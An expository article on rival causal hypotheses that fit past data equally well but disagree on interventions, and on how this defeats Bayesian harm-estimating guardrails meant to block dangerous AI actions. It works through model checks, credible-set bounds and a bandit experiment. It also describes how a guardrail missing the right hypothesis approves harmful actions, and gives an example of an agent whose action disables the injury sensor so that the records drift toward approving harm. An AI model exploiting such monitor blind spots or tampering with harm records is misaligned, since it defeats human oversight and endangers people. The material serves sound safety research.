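# Rival hypotheses that fit past observations but diverge on proposed actions

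## What does it mean to agree on the past and disagree about an action?

Observationally equivalent hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything anyone could learn by watching a system without intervening in it, but they can give different probabilities to what happens when someone does intervene. This is an old problem in statistics and econometrics. It now matters for AI safety too, because one proposed way to keep a powerful AI in check is to have a second system estimate how likely each action is to cause harm, and to block the action if the estimate is too high. The second system learns mainly from records of the past. If two hypotheses fit those records equally well and the system uses only one of them, its estimate for a new action can be badly wrong, and no one could detect the error from the records.

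### The two-variable example

Take two quantities, X and Y, for which a long log of paired readings exists. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, the pair follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the correlation is 0.8. Nobody has ever set either of them by hand. Here are two accounts of where the readings come from:

- Hypothesis A: X causes Y. X varies on its own, and Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.
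- Hypothesis B: Y causes X. Y varies on its own, and X = 0.8Y + noise, again with variance 0.36.

Under A, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. Under B, the same calculation with X and Y swapped gives X a variance of 1 and the same covariance. The means, variances and covariance determine a two-variable Gaussian distribution, so A and B imply the same joint distribution. They therefore give the same regression lines and assign the same probability to any log of readings, however long.

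Now an AI agent proposes to set X to 3, and Y above 2 counts as harm. Under A, the equation for Y still holds, so Y will have mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.6. The harm threshold is two thirds of a standard deviation below that mean, so the probability of harm is about 75%. Under B, X does not appear in the equation for Y, so Y keeps its mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and the probability of harm stays at about 2.3%. Giving A and B equal weight puts the probability at about 39%. A safety system that blocks actions above a 5% risk and uses only B would approve this action, even if A is true and the risk is about 75%.

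The hypotheses' predictions differ only when someone sets X. If X rises to 3 by itself, both hypotheses put the chance that Y is above 2 at about 75%, because that figure follows from the joint distribution, which they share. Under B, a high Y causes a high X, so forcing X up does not change Y.

Nor do A and B disagree about every action. The harm probabilities for four settings of X are these:

| Action | Under A | Under B | Equal mixture |
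|---|---|---|---|
| Set X to 0 | 0.04% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Set X to 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Set X to 2 | 25% | 2.3% | 14% |
| Set X to 3 | 75% | 2.3% | 39% |

At X = 1, A and B give the same risk of harm but predict different averages for Y (0.8 under A, 0 under B). At X = 0, B gives the higher risk. The risk exceeds 5% under A once X is above roughly 1.27, but never does under B. So a safety system that uses only B could work without failure at small settings of X and then fail at the first large one.

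Similar pairs appear in the literature. *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference* (Eslami, 2026) describes two linear Gaussian models that share one joint distribution. In the first, X drives Y with a slope of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1. In the second, Y drives X with a slope of about 0.49 and a noise variance of about 0.61. If someone intervenes to raise X by one unit, the mean of Y rises by 0.8 under the first model and stays the same under the second. Eslami proves more generally that any quantity that depends on the models only through their joint density takes the same value under both, so no such quantity can distinguish them. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2025) gives a more familiar example. Daily records of the weather and a barometer fit "weather drives the barometer" and "the barometer drives the weather" equally well. We know the first is right because we know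 from outside the records that pushing the needle up does not bring out the sun.

### The working terms

A hypothesis here is a full account of how the data arise that gives probabilities for both observations and the results of actions. A and B are hypotheses in this sense, but the statement "X and Y correlate at 0.8" is not, because it doesn't specify what happens when someone sets X.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the recorded data. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) describes two three-variable models that have exactly the same likelihood on any finite sample from their shared distribution. The same is true of A and B.

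The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in, say one half each for A and B. The posterior is its probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to prior times likelihood. For a pair of hypotheses this gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first factor on the right equals 1 for every possible log, so the probability of A stays at its prior value, whether that is 50% or 1%, no matter how many readings the log contains.

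An intervention, written do(X = 3), sets a variable from outside. Deleu formally defines it as replacing the mechanism that normally produces the variable with the fixed value, which leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. Under B, this removes the link from Y to X, so Y does not respond.

A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses a posterior over hypotheses, which the paper calls theories, and treats harm as a yes-or-no variable (here, whether Y exceeds 2). Bengio's blog post about that work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, explains that the estimate has to be made case by case while the system runs, because ordinary safety tests are spot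 checks and passing them doesn't show how the system behaves under conditions they didn't cover.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the guardrail that compares acting with abstaining. It intervenes when the log-odds of harm from an action exceed those from doing nothing by more than a set margin. In the two-variable example, leaving X alone carries a 2.3% risk under either hypothesis. Setting X to 3 raises the log-odds by about 4.8 under A, which is a very large increase, but does not change them under B. A guardrail that holds only B would therefore assign the dangerous action the same risk as inaction and would not intervene.

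A system can list two hypotheses, but realistic problems have so many that it has to work from a sample. Deleu counts about 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and no loops) over ten variables and about 10⁷² over twenty. An amortized sampler is a neural network trained to draw hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. Most of the computation goes into training, and later draws take little. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) built one called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. It assembles a causal graph edge by edge, and its training reward for a finished graph is the graph's prior probability times the probability of the data under that graph. For X and Y, a well-trained sampler would draw A about half the time and B the other half, and a guardrail that averaged over the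 draws would get about 39%.

### Two kinds of agreement

Hypotheses can agree on the past because there are few past observations, and in that case more observations of the same kind are enough to rule out the false one. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and a rival hypothesis puts it at 0.7. Each new reading adds, on average, about 0.037 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.8. After ten readings the odds have typically shifted by a factor of about 1.4, which is too little to decide between the two. After a hundred the factor is around 40, and after two hundred around 1,600.

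On average, a reading provides no evidence for A over B, so taking more readings does not help distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that, with independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the true theory if that theory is in the set and starts with a nonzero prior. Their proof also requires each theory in the set to give a different probability distribution over observations. A and B give the same distribution, so the theorem does not cover them.

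*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) makes this division more precise. Each causal mechanism can be thought of as a table that lists what a variable does for every combination of its causes. Some entries are blank because the combination has not come up yet, and more data will fill them in. Others are blank because the system, left to itself, never produces the combination. For this second kind, the paper proves a lower bound on error that depends on the two hypotheses that fit the data but disagree most about interventions. Any method that learns from observation alone must, in the worst case, err at least half as often as those two disagree, however large the sample.

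They also show the contrast on images. Each image contains three handwritten digits in coloured ink. The first digit determines which of the other two is chosen (the left one if the first is small, the right one if it is large), and the label is whether the chosen digit is 5 or more. Large digits are always reddish and small ones greenish, so a network can get every label right by using either the shapes or the colours. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But they had learned to use the colours, and when the researchers edited a single digit, by recolouring it or swapping it for one of the other size, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based label in 26% of cases. In a second version, one digit in ten had a random colour, and the error on edited images fell to 3% as the training set grew.

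The coincidence in this laboratory setup is perfect by design, which is rarer outside the laboratory, so the second version is informative. With a modest share of mismatched digits, ordinary data exposed a rival that no amount of data could expose in the first version. Whether data can expose a rival depends as much on how the data came about as on the hypotheses.

Modellers in biology have separate terms for the two situations. They call a parameter practically non-identifiable when limited or noisy data leave its value uncertain, and structurally non-identifiable when the recorded outputs cannot determine it at all. *Parameter inference for stochastic reaction models of ion channel gating* formally defines a parameter as structurally non-identifiable when adjusting the other parameters can fully compensate for a change in it, leaving the likelihood unchanged. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural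 Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* adds that this property belongs to the model and the measurement scheme together. If causes come before their effects, a log with time stamps fine enough to show whether X or Y moves first could therefore separate A from B without an intervention. Resolving the second kind of agreement thus requires an intervention, a new kind of measurement, or further assumptions.

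### Rivals held and rivals missing

It also matters whether the system considers the rival hypothesis at all. Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a committee of wise humans whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A simple vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The cautious rule is to use the highest risk of harm that any member predicts, since the true risk cannot be higher. With A and B both on the committee, the vote gives 39% and the cautious rule gives 75%. Either figure blocks the action, so the guardrail can make this decision without determining which hypothesis is true. Some such ties are harmless, as when one model has a mass in kilograms determine the mass in pounds and another has the reverse, an example from Bengio and colleagues (2026).

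All of this assumes that the correct hypothesis is among those the system holds. An unrepresented rival is a hypothesis that the system does not hold but that fits the data about as well as the ones in use. Everything that follows concerns this case. In the two-variable example, A can be missing in three ways.

The designers may have left A out of the hypothesis class, for instance because they thought of X as a gauge and allowed arrows into it but none out of it. The assumption that the true hypothesis is among those under consideration is called realizability. The 2026 design explicitly requires it, on the ground that natural language, mathematics and computer code, at unrestricted length, can express every known scientific model. This is a fair defence of the class, but it does not help with the other two routes, where A is expressible and still plays no part in the decision.

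One of these is the prior. If A's prior probability is below about 3.8%, the averaged risk of setting X to 3 stays under 5% and the action is allowed. Because the hypotheses assign equal likelihoods to passive data, no amount of it will raise A's probability above the prior.

The other is the sampler. A network that has learned to draw only B will consistently report a risk of 2.3%. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) points out that the usual quality measures for neural samplers are averages over the sampler's own output, so regions it never samples contribute nothing to them. Systems that keep only one best-fitting model have a cruder version of the same problem. Weichwald and Peters note that when two models tie on likelihood, the choice between them may depend on starting values, the optimisation technique or numerical precision.

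Keeping a variety of hypotheses is no protection either. In a third account, an unmeasured variable drives both X and Y, and neither affects the other. With suitable coefficients, this account gives the same joint distribution, and setting X to 3 still leaves the risk at 2.3%. A system that holds only this account and B has two different causal explanations. Both pass any comparison between the log and data simulated from them, and both predict a risk low enough to approve the action. They agree on the action only because the system has left out A, which predicts a different risk.

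Khanzadeh and colleagues encountered this in some of their image networks. Their method tries interventions until the surviving candidate explanations agree on all the remaining interventions within a set range, then certifies the result. In three networks, setting one internal signal had no effect on the output, but every candidate assumed it did. Since the candidates all agreed about that signal, the method did not require testing it. When the permitted interventions included setting it, 97% of the runs at the widest range ended with a void certificate.

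## Why do checks of fit raise no alarm?

A check of fit compares the recorded data with data the fitted hypotheses would produce. A and B produce the same data, so a system that holds only B will pass the comparison even if A is true, whichever feature of the data the designers compare.

### A posterior predictive check on the example

The standard check in Bayesian statistics is the posterior predictive check. It is based on the idea that a good model should generate data that look like the observations (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019, *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*). The analyst chooses a statistic, which is a single number computed from a dataset, and then simulates many replicated datasets. For each one, the computer draws a hypothesis from the posterior and uses it to generate as many readings as the real log has. The posterior predictive p-value is the share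 of replicates whose statistic is at or above the real value, and a p-value close to 0 or 1 is the alarm.

Suppose A is true, the log has 10,000 readings and the system holds only B. Because the worry is about high settings of X, the analyst checks the average of Y over the readings in which X is above 2. About 230 readings qualify, and suppose their average in the real log is 1.93. To make a replicate under B, the computer draws 10,000 values of Y, calculates X = 0.8Y + noise for each, and takes the same average. Across many replicates, this average centres on 1.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Roughly a quarter of the replicates exceed 1.93, so B passes the check comfortably.

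This check is sensitive by ordinary standards. If the system's hypothesis had a correlation of 0.7, which is off by 0.1, the replicates would centre on 1.66 and the real value would lie more than five standard deviations away. Yet the check does not detect a hypothesis that reverses the direction of causation and understates the risk of setting X to 3 by a factor of more than thirty.

### Why no other statistic would do better

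Any check of this kind computes its verdict from the data D, the held hypotheses H and the random numbers U used in the simulation. Call the verdict g(D, H, U). The starting hypotheses and the random numbers are the same whichever hypothesis is true, and D has the same distribution under A as under B. The verdict therefore has the same distribution too, and

P(alarm | A is true) = P(alarm | B is true).

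The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate, meaning the chance of an alarm when the held hypothesis is correct. If the analyst sets it at 5%, the check will also raise an alarm 5% of the time when A is true, through the same chance variation in the sample. An alarm is therefore no evidence for A. This is still true if the log is longer. It is also true if the analyst runs a hundred statistics at once, because g can be any combination of them, or lets the system revise its hypotheses after seeing D, because the revision is then part of g.

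Weichwald and Peters also point out that a goodness-of-fit test on passive data can falsify a model of what people will observe, but falsifying a model of interventions requires the results of interventions. The definitions used in model checking reflect this limit. Moran and colleagues call a model correct when its predictive distribution matches the distribution of the observations, so B is correct by that definition even in a world where A is true.

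A pass is no more informative than an alarm. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that a good p-value supports a model only to the extent that the p-value would probably have been bad if the model were false. They call this the severity of the test, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Here B passes 95% of the time whether A or B is true, so a pass does not change the odds between them.

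The proof covers only rivals that agree on everything in the log, so it would not cover the pair if the time stamps were fine enough to separate A from B.

### Held-out data and model comparison

A well-known weakness of posterior predictive checks is that they use the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Moran and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a regression that has 100 coefficients and only 50 data points. When they let the coefficients vary too freely, the model overfitted badly but still passed the posterior predictive check. It failed their own version of the check, which compares data simulated from the fitted model with data left out of the fitting.

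Holding out data guards against overfitting, but it can't distinguish A from B. The held-out readings come from the same process as the rest, and A and B give each of them the same probability density, so their held-out scores are identical. Cross-validation repeats this test with a different part of the log left out each time, and A and B tie in every round.

A variable that has no effect on an outcome can also predict it better than a cause does. In an example from Weichwald and Peters, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = 10Y + noise. X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. X₂ then accounts for 99.5% of the variance in Y, and X₁ for only half. X₂ will score far above X₁ in any held-out comparison of the two as predictors, although changing X₁ affects Y and changing X₂ does not.

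*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predictive checks like these from comparative ones, which compare the current model with alternatives. The usual comparative measure is the Bayes factor. When the coefficients of A and B are fixed, it is the likelihood ratio from the previous section, which equals 1. In practice nobody knows the coefficients, so the system averages the likelihood over a prior for them, which gives the marginal likelihood.

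The tie can survive this averaging. Li, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks*, set out the condition: the score of a causal graph has to be a product of terms, one for each variable, and each term has to be the marginal likelihood of the variable together with its causes, divided by that of the causes alone. For the two-variable log, with p(x, y) the marginal likelihood of all the readings and p(x) and p(y) those of the separate columns, this gives

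- X → Y: p(x) × p(x, y)/p(x) = p(x, y)
- Y → X: p(y) × p(x, y)/p(y) = p(x, y)

The Bayes factor is again 1, so the odds do not change. The same holds for larger graphs. A Markov equivalence class is the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences, and *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) proves that all its members get the same score. The proof turns one member into another by reversing one arrow at a time, and each reversal leaves the score unchanged.

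An exact tie requires matching priors on the coefficients. According to *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026), only two Bayesian scores guarantee a tie, one for categorical data and one for linear Gaussian models. Deleu describes both as scores for learning causal graphs with GFlowNets. Under other priors the Bayes factor can differ from 1, but in a model as simple as this one it approaches a constant as the log grows. That constant depends on how the two priors spread their weight over the coefficients.

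More data therefore narrow the posterior down to the equivalence class and then stop helping. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on simulated datasets to answer causal questions about new ones. It proves that if the prior gives weight to models in which the data do not determine the causal answer, the network's estimate will in general fail to converge on the truth. Ma and colleagues therefore train only on models that satisfy assumptions chosen by an expert, such as that nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and outcome. This makes the estimates converge, but it deliberately excludes the rival models. If the expert is wrong, the network will give a wrong answer with high confidence, and its fit to the data need not reveal the error. For users who doubt the assumptions, Ma and colleagues recommend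 a separate sensitivity analysis.

Newer detectors have the same limit. Liu and colleagues compute the ordinary posterior and a second set of weights, chosen so that the weighted mixture of hypotheses predicts the data well, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. If no single hypothesis is adequate, the two sets of weights tend to differ. In a seismology case study, the comparison identified cases in which the model had the wrong sensor locations. But every mixture of A and B predicts the data equally well, so the penalty keeps the second set of weights at the prior. The ordinary posterior also equals the prior, so the comparison shows no difference. It can't show one in a system that holds only B either, because there is no second hypothesis to mix with B.

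Tests of the sampler would not reveal that A is missing either. A calibration test draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates data from it, and compares the network's posterior with the hypothesis that produced the data. If the prior leaves out A, no simulated case starts from A. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, note that a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass such a test perfectly. They regard almost all practical diagnostics as necessary but not sufficient, so a result can pass and still be wrong in ways that matter for its use.

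### Rivals that almost agree

Exact ties are a limiting case. Suppose instead that A is true and that each observation adds, on average, d to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. The unit is the nat. Because the likelihoods of independent observations multiply, their logarithms add, and after n observations the expected total is nd. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so starting from even odds it takes

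n ≈ 3/d

observations to reach them. For the rival correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 in the previous section, d is 0.037 and about 80 readings are enough. If d is one in a thousand, it takes 3,000, and if d is one in a million, three million.

These figures are averages. If the difference is spread evenly over the readings, the log-odds after three million of them have a standard deviation of about 2.4. Around half of logs of this length would fall short of 20 to 1, and about one in nine would still favour the false hypothesis. A 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1 takes between ten and eleven million readings. If the rival starts with a prior probability of 1%, the average number of readings needed rises to about 7.6 million.

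A very small d can also come from a few highly informative readings. Suppose an operator sets X to 1 by hand in one of every 511,000 readings and records doing so. Each such reading provides about 0.51 nats of evidence in favour of A, so d for the whole log is one in a million. Three million readings would include about six of these interventions, which would provide all the evidence.

A system with both hypotheses finds that evidence by computing the odds. A system with only B has no second likelihood to compare, so whether it finds the evidence depends on the statistic it uses. The total log-likelihood, a common measure of overall fit, varies by chance by about 1,700 nats for a log of this size, so six readings will not change it noticeably. The average of Y over the six interventions is much better. Under B it should be near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.41, while under A it will typically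 be around 0.8, far enough from 0 to look suspicious.

### Checks built for causal models

In *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016), Tran, Ruiz and colleagues adapted posterior predictive checks to models of interventions. In their framework, each unit, such as a patient or a school class, has one potential outcome with the treatment and another without it, and the data show only one of the two. Their causal model consists of an assignment model, which gives the probability that a unit receives the treatment given its recorded characteristics, and an outcome model, which covers both potential outcomes.

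Tran and colleagues check the treatment assignment model and the outcome model separately. The assignment check is a standard posterior predictive check, for instance on the average log-likelihood of the actual treatment decisions. The outcome check is harder because half the outcomes are missing. Filling them in from the outcome model biases the check, since the filled-in values agree with that model by construction. Tran and colleagues calculate the bias for a treated outcome as (π − 1)(μ* − μ), where π is the probability of treatment, μ* is the true expected value and μ is the model's. This leaves only π(μ* − μ) of the model's error visible, which is 1% of the error if one unit in a hundred gets the treatment.

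The weighted check uses inverse-probability weights instead of filled-in values. It divides each treated unit's contribution to the statistic by that unit's probability of treatment. If the probability is 0.25, each treated unit counts four times, for itself and for three similar untreated units. The weighted statistic is correct on average if the assignment model is correct. In a simulation with 10,000 units, an outcome model that ignored one of ten relevant characteristics failed the weighted check but passed the filled-in version. With real data on pest control in city apartments, the weighted check rejected a model because the cockroach counts varied more than the model allowed.

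All of this depends on unconfoundedness, the assumption that among units with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. Tran and colleagues say that this assumption cannot be tested directly, and they recommend other methods for judging whether it is plausible. The correlation between a unit's two potential outcomes is also untestable. If X is the treatment, unconfoundedness holds under A, where X varies on its own, and fails under B, where Y drives X. A check that assumes unconfoundedness therefore rules out B in advance, whatever the data.

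One response, used in *A Subjective Bayesian Approach to Address Unchecked Assumptions in a Causal Analysis* (2026), is to assign a prior probability to the identifying assumptions all being true, and then look for the smallest prior at which the analysis still finds a nonzero effect. The 3.8% in the previous section, the prior for A at which the guardrail starts to block, is a similar figure. Both figures show how much a decision depends on the assumption, but neither tests whether it is true.

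The weights themselves break down for an action that nobody has taken. They work because a unit gets the treatment with probability π and then counts 1/π times, which makes its expected count π × 1/π = 1. With π = 0 this becomes 0 × 1/0, which is undefined. A computer program may not report an error, because it computes weights only for the actions that units actually received. No unit received the new action, so the sum has no terms and comes out as zero. Actions that are merely rare cause a milder version of the problem: if the probability is one in a thousand, a log of 10,000 cases contains about ten, each with a weight of 1,000, and the whole check depends on them. (A later section covers how much overlap between past and proposed actions an estimate needs.)

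In the two-variable log, X exceeds 3 without intervention in about 13 of every 10,000 readings. Weights for high values of X therefore exist, and the check can run. But nobody set X in those readings, so using them to judge do(X = 3) again assumes unconfoundedness.

### The case for severe tests

Statisticians who rely on these checks know that good overall fit is not enough. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) recommend severe tests, which are checks that are likely to fail if the model would mislead on the questions that matter most, but they say there is no general way to choose them. In practice, they also consider whether a poor fit affects the decision. In a study of households with arsenic in their wells in Bangladesh, one model predicted badly for 10 to 15 households that had very high arsenic levels and did not want to switch wells. The researchers did not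 correct this because models that fitted better would have led to the same recommendations.

Unlike a Bayes factor, which needs both hypotheses, a predictive check can discredit a model before anyone has thought of a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics, which clearly had problems at the start of the twentieth century, before relativity was available. In the log with six interventions, an analyst who had never considered A but cared about the effect of setting X would still look at the right readings.

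The advice cannot be followed when the log has no such readings. A severe test of B's prediction for do(X = 3) would need a statistic whose distribution differs between A and B, and the proof above shows that there is none. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the best available test would catch the error only 5% of the time. Gelman and Shalizi concede in a footnote that no model is safe from criticism even if it passes all possible checks, and they name non-identifiability as a reason. They also doubt that putting a prior on a quantity the data cannot determine solves the problem, and they prefer to report bounds.

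Their advice for choosing between two models is to build a larger one that includes both, but fit to past data can't determine the risk in the larger model either. Take a model in which X affects Y with an unknown slope and a hidden variable may affect both. For any slope, a suitable hidden variable reproduces the correlation of 0.8, so the likelihood is the same for a slope of 0 as for a slope of 0.8. Yet setting X to 3 carries a 2.3% risk of harm if the slope is 0 and a 75% risk if it is 0.8. The larger model makes this uncertainty visible, but any probability of harm it gives depends on the prior for the slope, and the model would pass every check of fit whatever that prior was.

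Analysts can still usefully ask how severe a check is before running it. If they cannot name a recorded quantity that would look different for a dangerous action, they know in advance that a pass will be no reason to approve the action.

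## What happens to a safety guardrail when the rival is missing?

A guardrail that holds both A and B can block a dangerous action without determining which is true. Deleu similarly argues for keeping a whole posterior, because committing to an arbitrary one of several equally well-fitting models can lead to unsafe decisions. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues proves guarantees for such guardrails, assuming the true hypothesis is in the set and has a prior above zero. If the true hypothesis is missing, the guardrail still reports a risk for every action, but the guarantees no longer apply.

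### Two bounds on the risk of harm

One of the guarantees is for independent observations. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability, under that hypothesis, that the proposed action causes harm. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its estimate. After enough observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, because the true hypothesis has the highest posterior and another hypothesis can only have a larger product if harm is more likely under it. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

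The theorem does not cover A and B, because it applies only to hypotheses with distinct distributions over observations. If A is true and has a prior of 1%, its posterior stays at 1% however long the log is. For setting X to 3, A's posterior times its predicted risk is 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, while B's is 0.99 × 0.023 = 0.023. The guardrail therefore picks B and reports a risk of 2.3%.

The other guarantee needs neither independent observations nor distinct hypotheses. It relies on data being unlikely to count heavily against a true hypothesis. For any δ, the chance that the posterior of the true hypothesis ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the prior is 10%, for example, the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 0.5%. The proof uses the reciprocal of this posterior, which does not rise on average when the hypothesis is true. The reciprocal therefore has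 at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing 20-fold, just as a gambler with no edge has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning a stake into 20 times as much.

The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in this credible set predicts. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set always contains the true hypothesis and the estimate is never below the true risk.

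If the system holds only A and B, A's posterior always equals its prior, so A is in the set whenever it is less probable than B but has a prior of at least α. (It is always in the set if it is the more probable of the two.) These are the estimates for setting X to 3, with α at 0.5%:

| Prior of A | Average over the posterior | Largest product | Credible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 75% | 75% |
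| 3.5% | 4.8% | 75% | 75% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

At a 5% threshold, the average blocks the action only in the top row, while the credible set blocks it in every row except the last.

For a prior of 1%, the general theorem is weaker than the results in the table. It guarantees only about a 50% chance that the set always contains A, because A's posterior could fall for a while by chance in a larger collection of hypotheses. That cannot happen here because A and B always tie.

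### The exploding bandit

The drawback of a low α is that a single alarming hypothesis is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues measured this drawback in a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, as on a row of slot machines, and receives a random reward.

The bandit has ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten binary features, and all the arms share a hidden list of ten binary weights. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and each pull adds noise with a variance of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward to expect from the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 pulls. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the arms most likely to trigger an explosion. The 1,024 possible lists of weights start with equal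 probability.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. Two used the bounds above, one used the average over the posterior, and one used the true weights, which would not be available in practice. If a guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended.

The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths (explosions) when it rejected arms with even a low risk of harm, but many when it allowed risks of up to 10%, since 25 pulls at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. The averaging guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

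The credible-set guardrail's results depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at the higher thresholds. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. The agent earned more up to a point, but at the 10% threshold so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as cautious as the credible set with a low α, although the bandit violates the assumptions behind its bound.

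The definition of the credible set helps explain the deaths at high α. When all 1,024 lists have the same probability, the set contains only the first 1/α lists, with ties broken arbitrarily. At α = 0.1, the guardrail therefore starts by checking only ten of the 1,024 lists. The theorem offers no protection here either, since it is informative only if α is below the true list's prior of 1/1,024.

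In a separate run without rejections or explosions, the estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for large α, this was mostly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, it usually underestimated the risk. So a high overall rate of cautious estimates can hide errors on the most dangerous actions.

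In every episode the true weights were among the 1,024 lists, so the experiment shows the downside of caution but does not test a guardrail that lacks the true hypothesis. The same game could test this. Suppose only one arm has the seventh feature, nobody has pulled that arm, and the other weights are already known. Suppose also that the arm's average reward is two points below the explosion threshold if the seventh weight is 0, a 2.3% risk, and one point below if the weight is 1, a 16% risk. Pulling other arms can't show which weight is right. With a 10% limit on risk, a guardrail using the credible set would report 16% and reject the arm. Averaging would give 9% and allow it. A guardrail that lacked every list with a 1 in the seventh place would report 2.3% and allow the arm, and all its past observations would be consistent with that figure.

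### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

A guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm, partly from records. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses about what an entry of "harm" in those records means. It could mean that harm occurred, as intended, or only that the recording process registered harm. As long as the recording is accurate, both hypotheses fit the records equally well, so the records leave the odds between them at their prior value.

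Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds, and an agent proposes an action that has a 90% chance of injuring someone and would also disable the sensor that detects injuries. The risk is 90% if harm means injury and zero if it means a registered injury. The average risk is 45% and the highest risk in the credible set is 90%, so both methods block the action. A guardrail that uses only the second definition calculates zero risk and approves it.

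If the action somehow goes ahead, the log shows no harm. This entry had a probability of 10% under the first meaning and 100% under the second, so the failure produces evidence against the first meaning, which is the correct one. The odds on the first meaning fall to 1 to 10, and the average risk for another such action falls to about 8%. After a second such entry, the risk is 0.9%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold starts to approve these actions.

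Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α makes it very likely that both meanings stay in the credible set until the recording first fails. If the correct hypothesis treats tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. This protection requires the guardrail to hold the correct meaning from the start. (A later section returns to the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows about events that the sensors miss.)

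### When the true hypothesis is outside the class

If the designers leave A out of the class, its prior is zero. No α is small enough to satisfy the second theorem's condition, and the first theorem does not apply either.

The posterior may still look entirely normal. When the true hypothesis is missing and observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose distributions over observations are closest to the true one. B's distribution is identical to A's, so the posterior concentrates on B just as it would if B were true.

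Other omissions are easier to notice. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin, but the system considers only a coin biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The posterior never stops swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. If the biased coins come up heads 60% and 40% of the time, the posterior has about a 91% chance of giving more than 99% to one of them after 10,000 tosses. A check of fit would quickly reveal the mistake, since about half the tosses come up heads and neither hypothesis predicts that, whereas omitting A leaves no such mismatch.

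The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues deals with this problem by assuming realizability, which means that the class of causal models contains at least one correct model. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true probability distribution. Every model in the class also has a prior probability above zero.

Assuming that the class contains the correct model is a strong assumption, even if the class can express every known scientific model, because the correct model has to describe everything relevant at once. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. A complete theory of the data will usually be too large to compute with, so the paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for a single model that gets everything right.

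### When the prior is too small

A broad class has to spread its prior over many hypotheses. In the 2026 design, a model's prior falls exponentially with the length of its description. If each extra bit halves the prior, a version of A that takes 20 more bits to write than B starts with about a millionth of B's probability. That version adds almost nothing to the average risk, and it enters the credible set only if α is below about one in a million.

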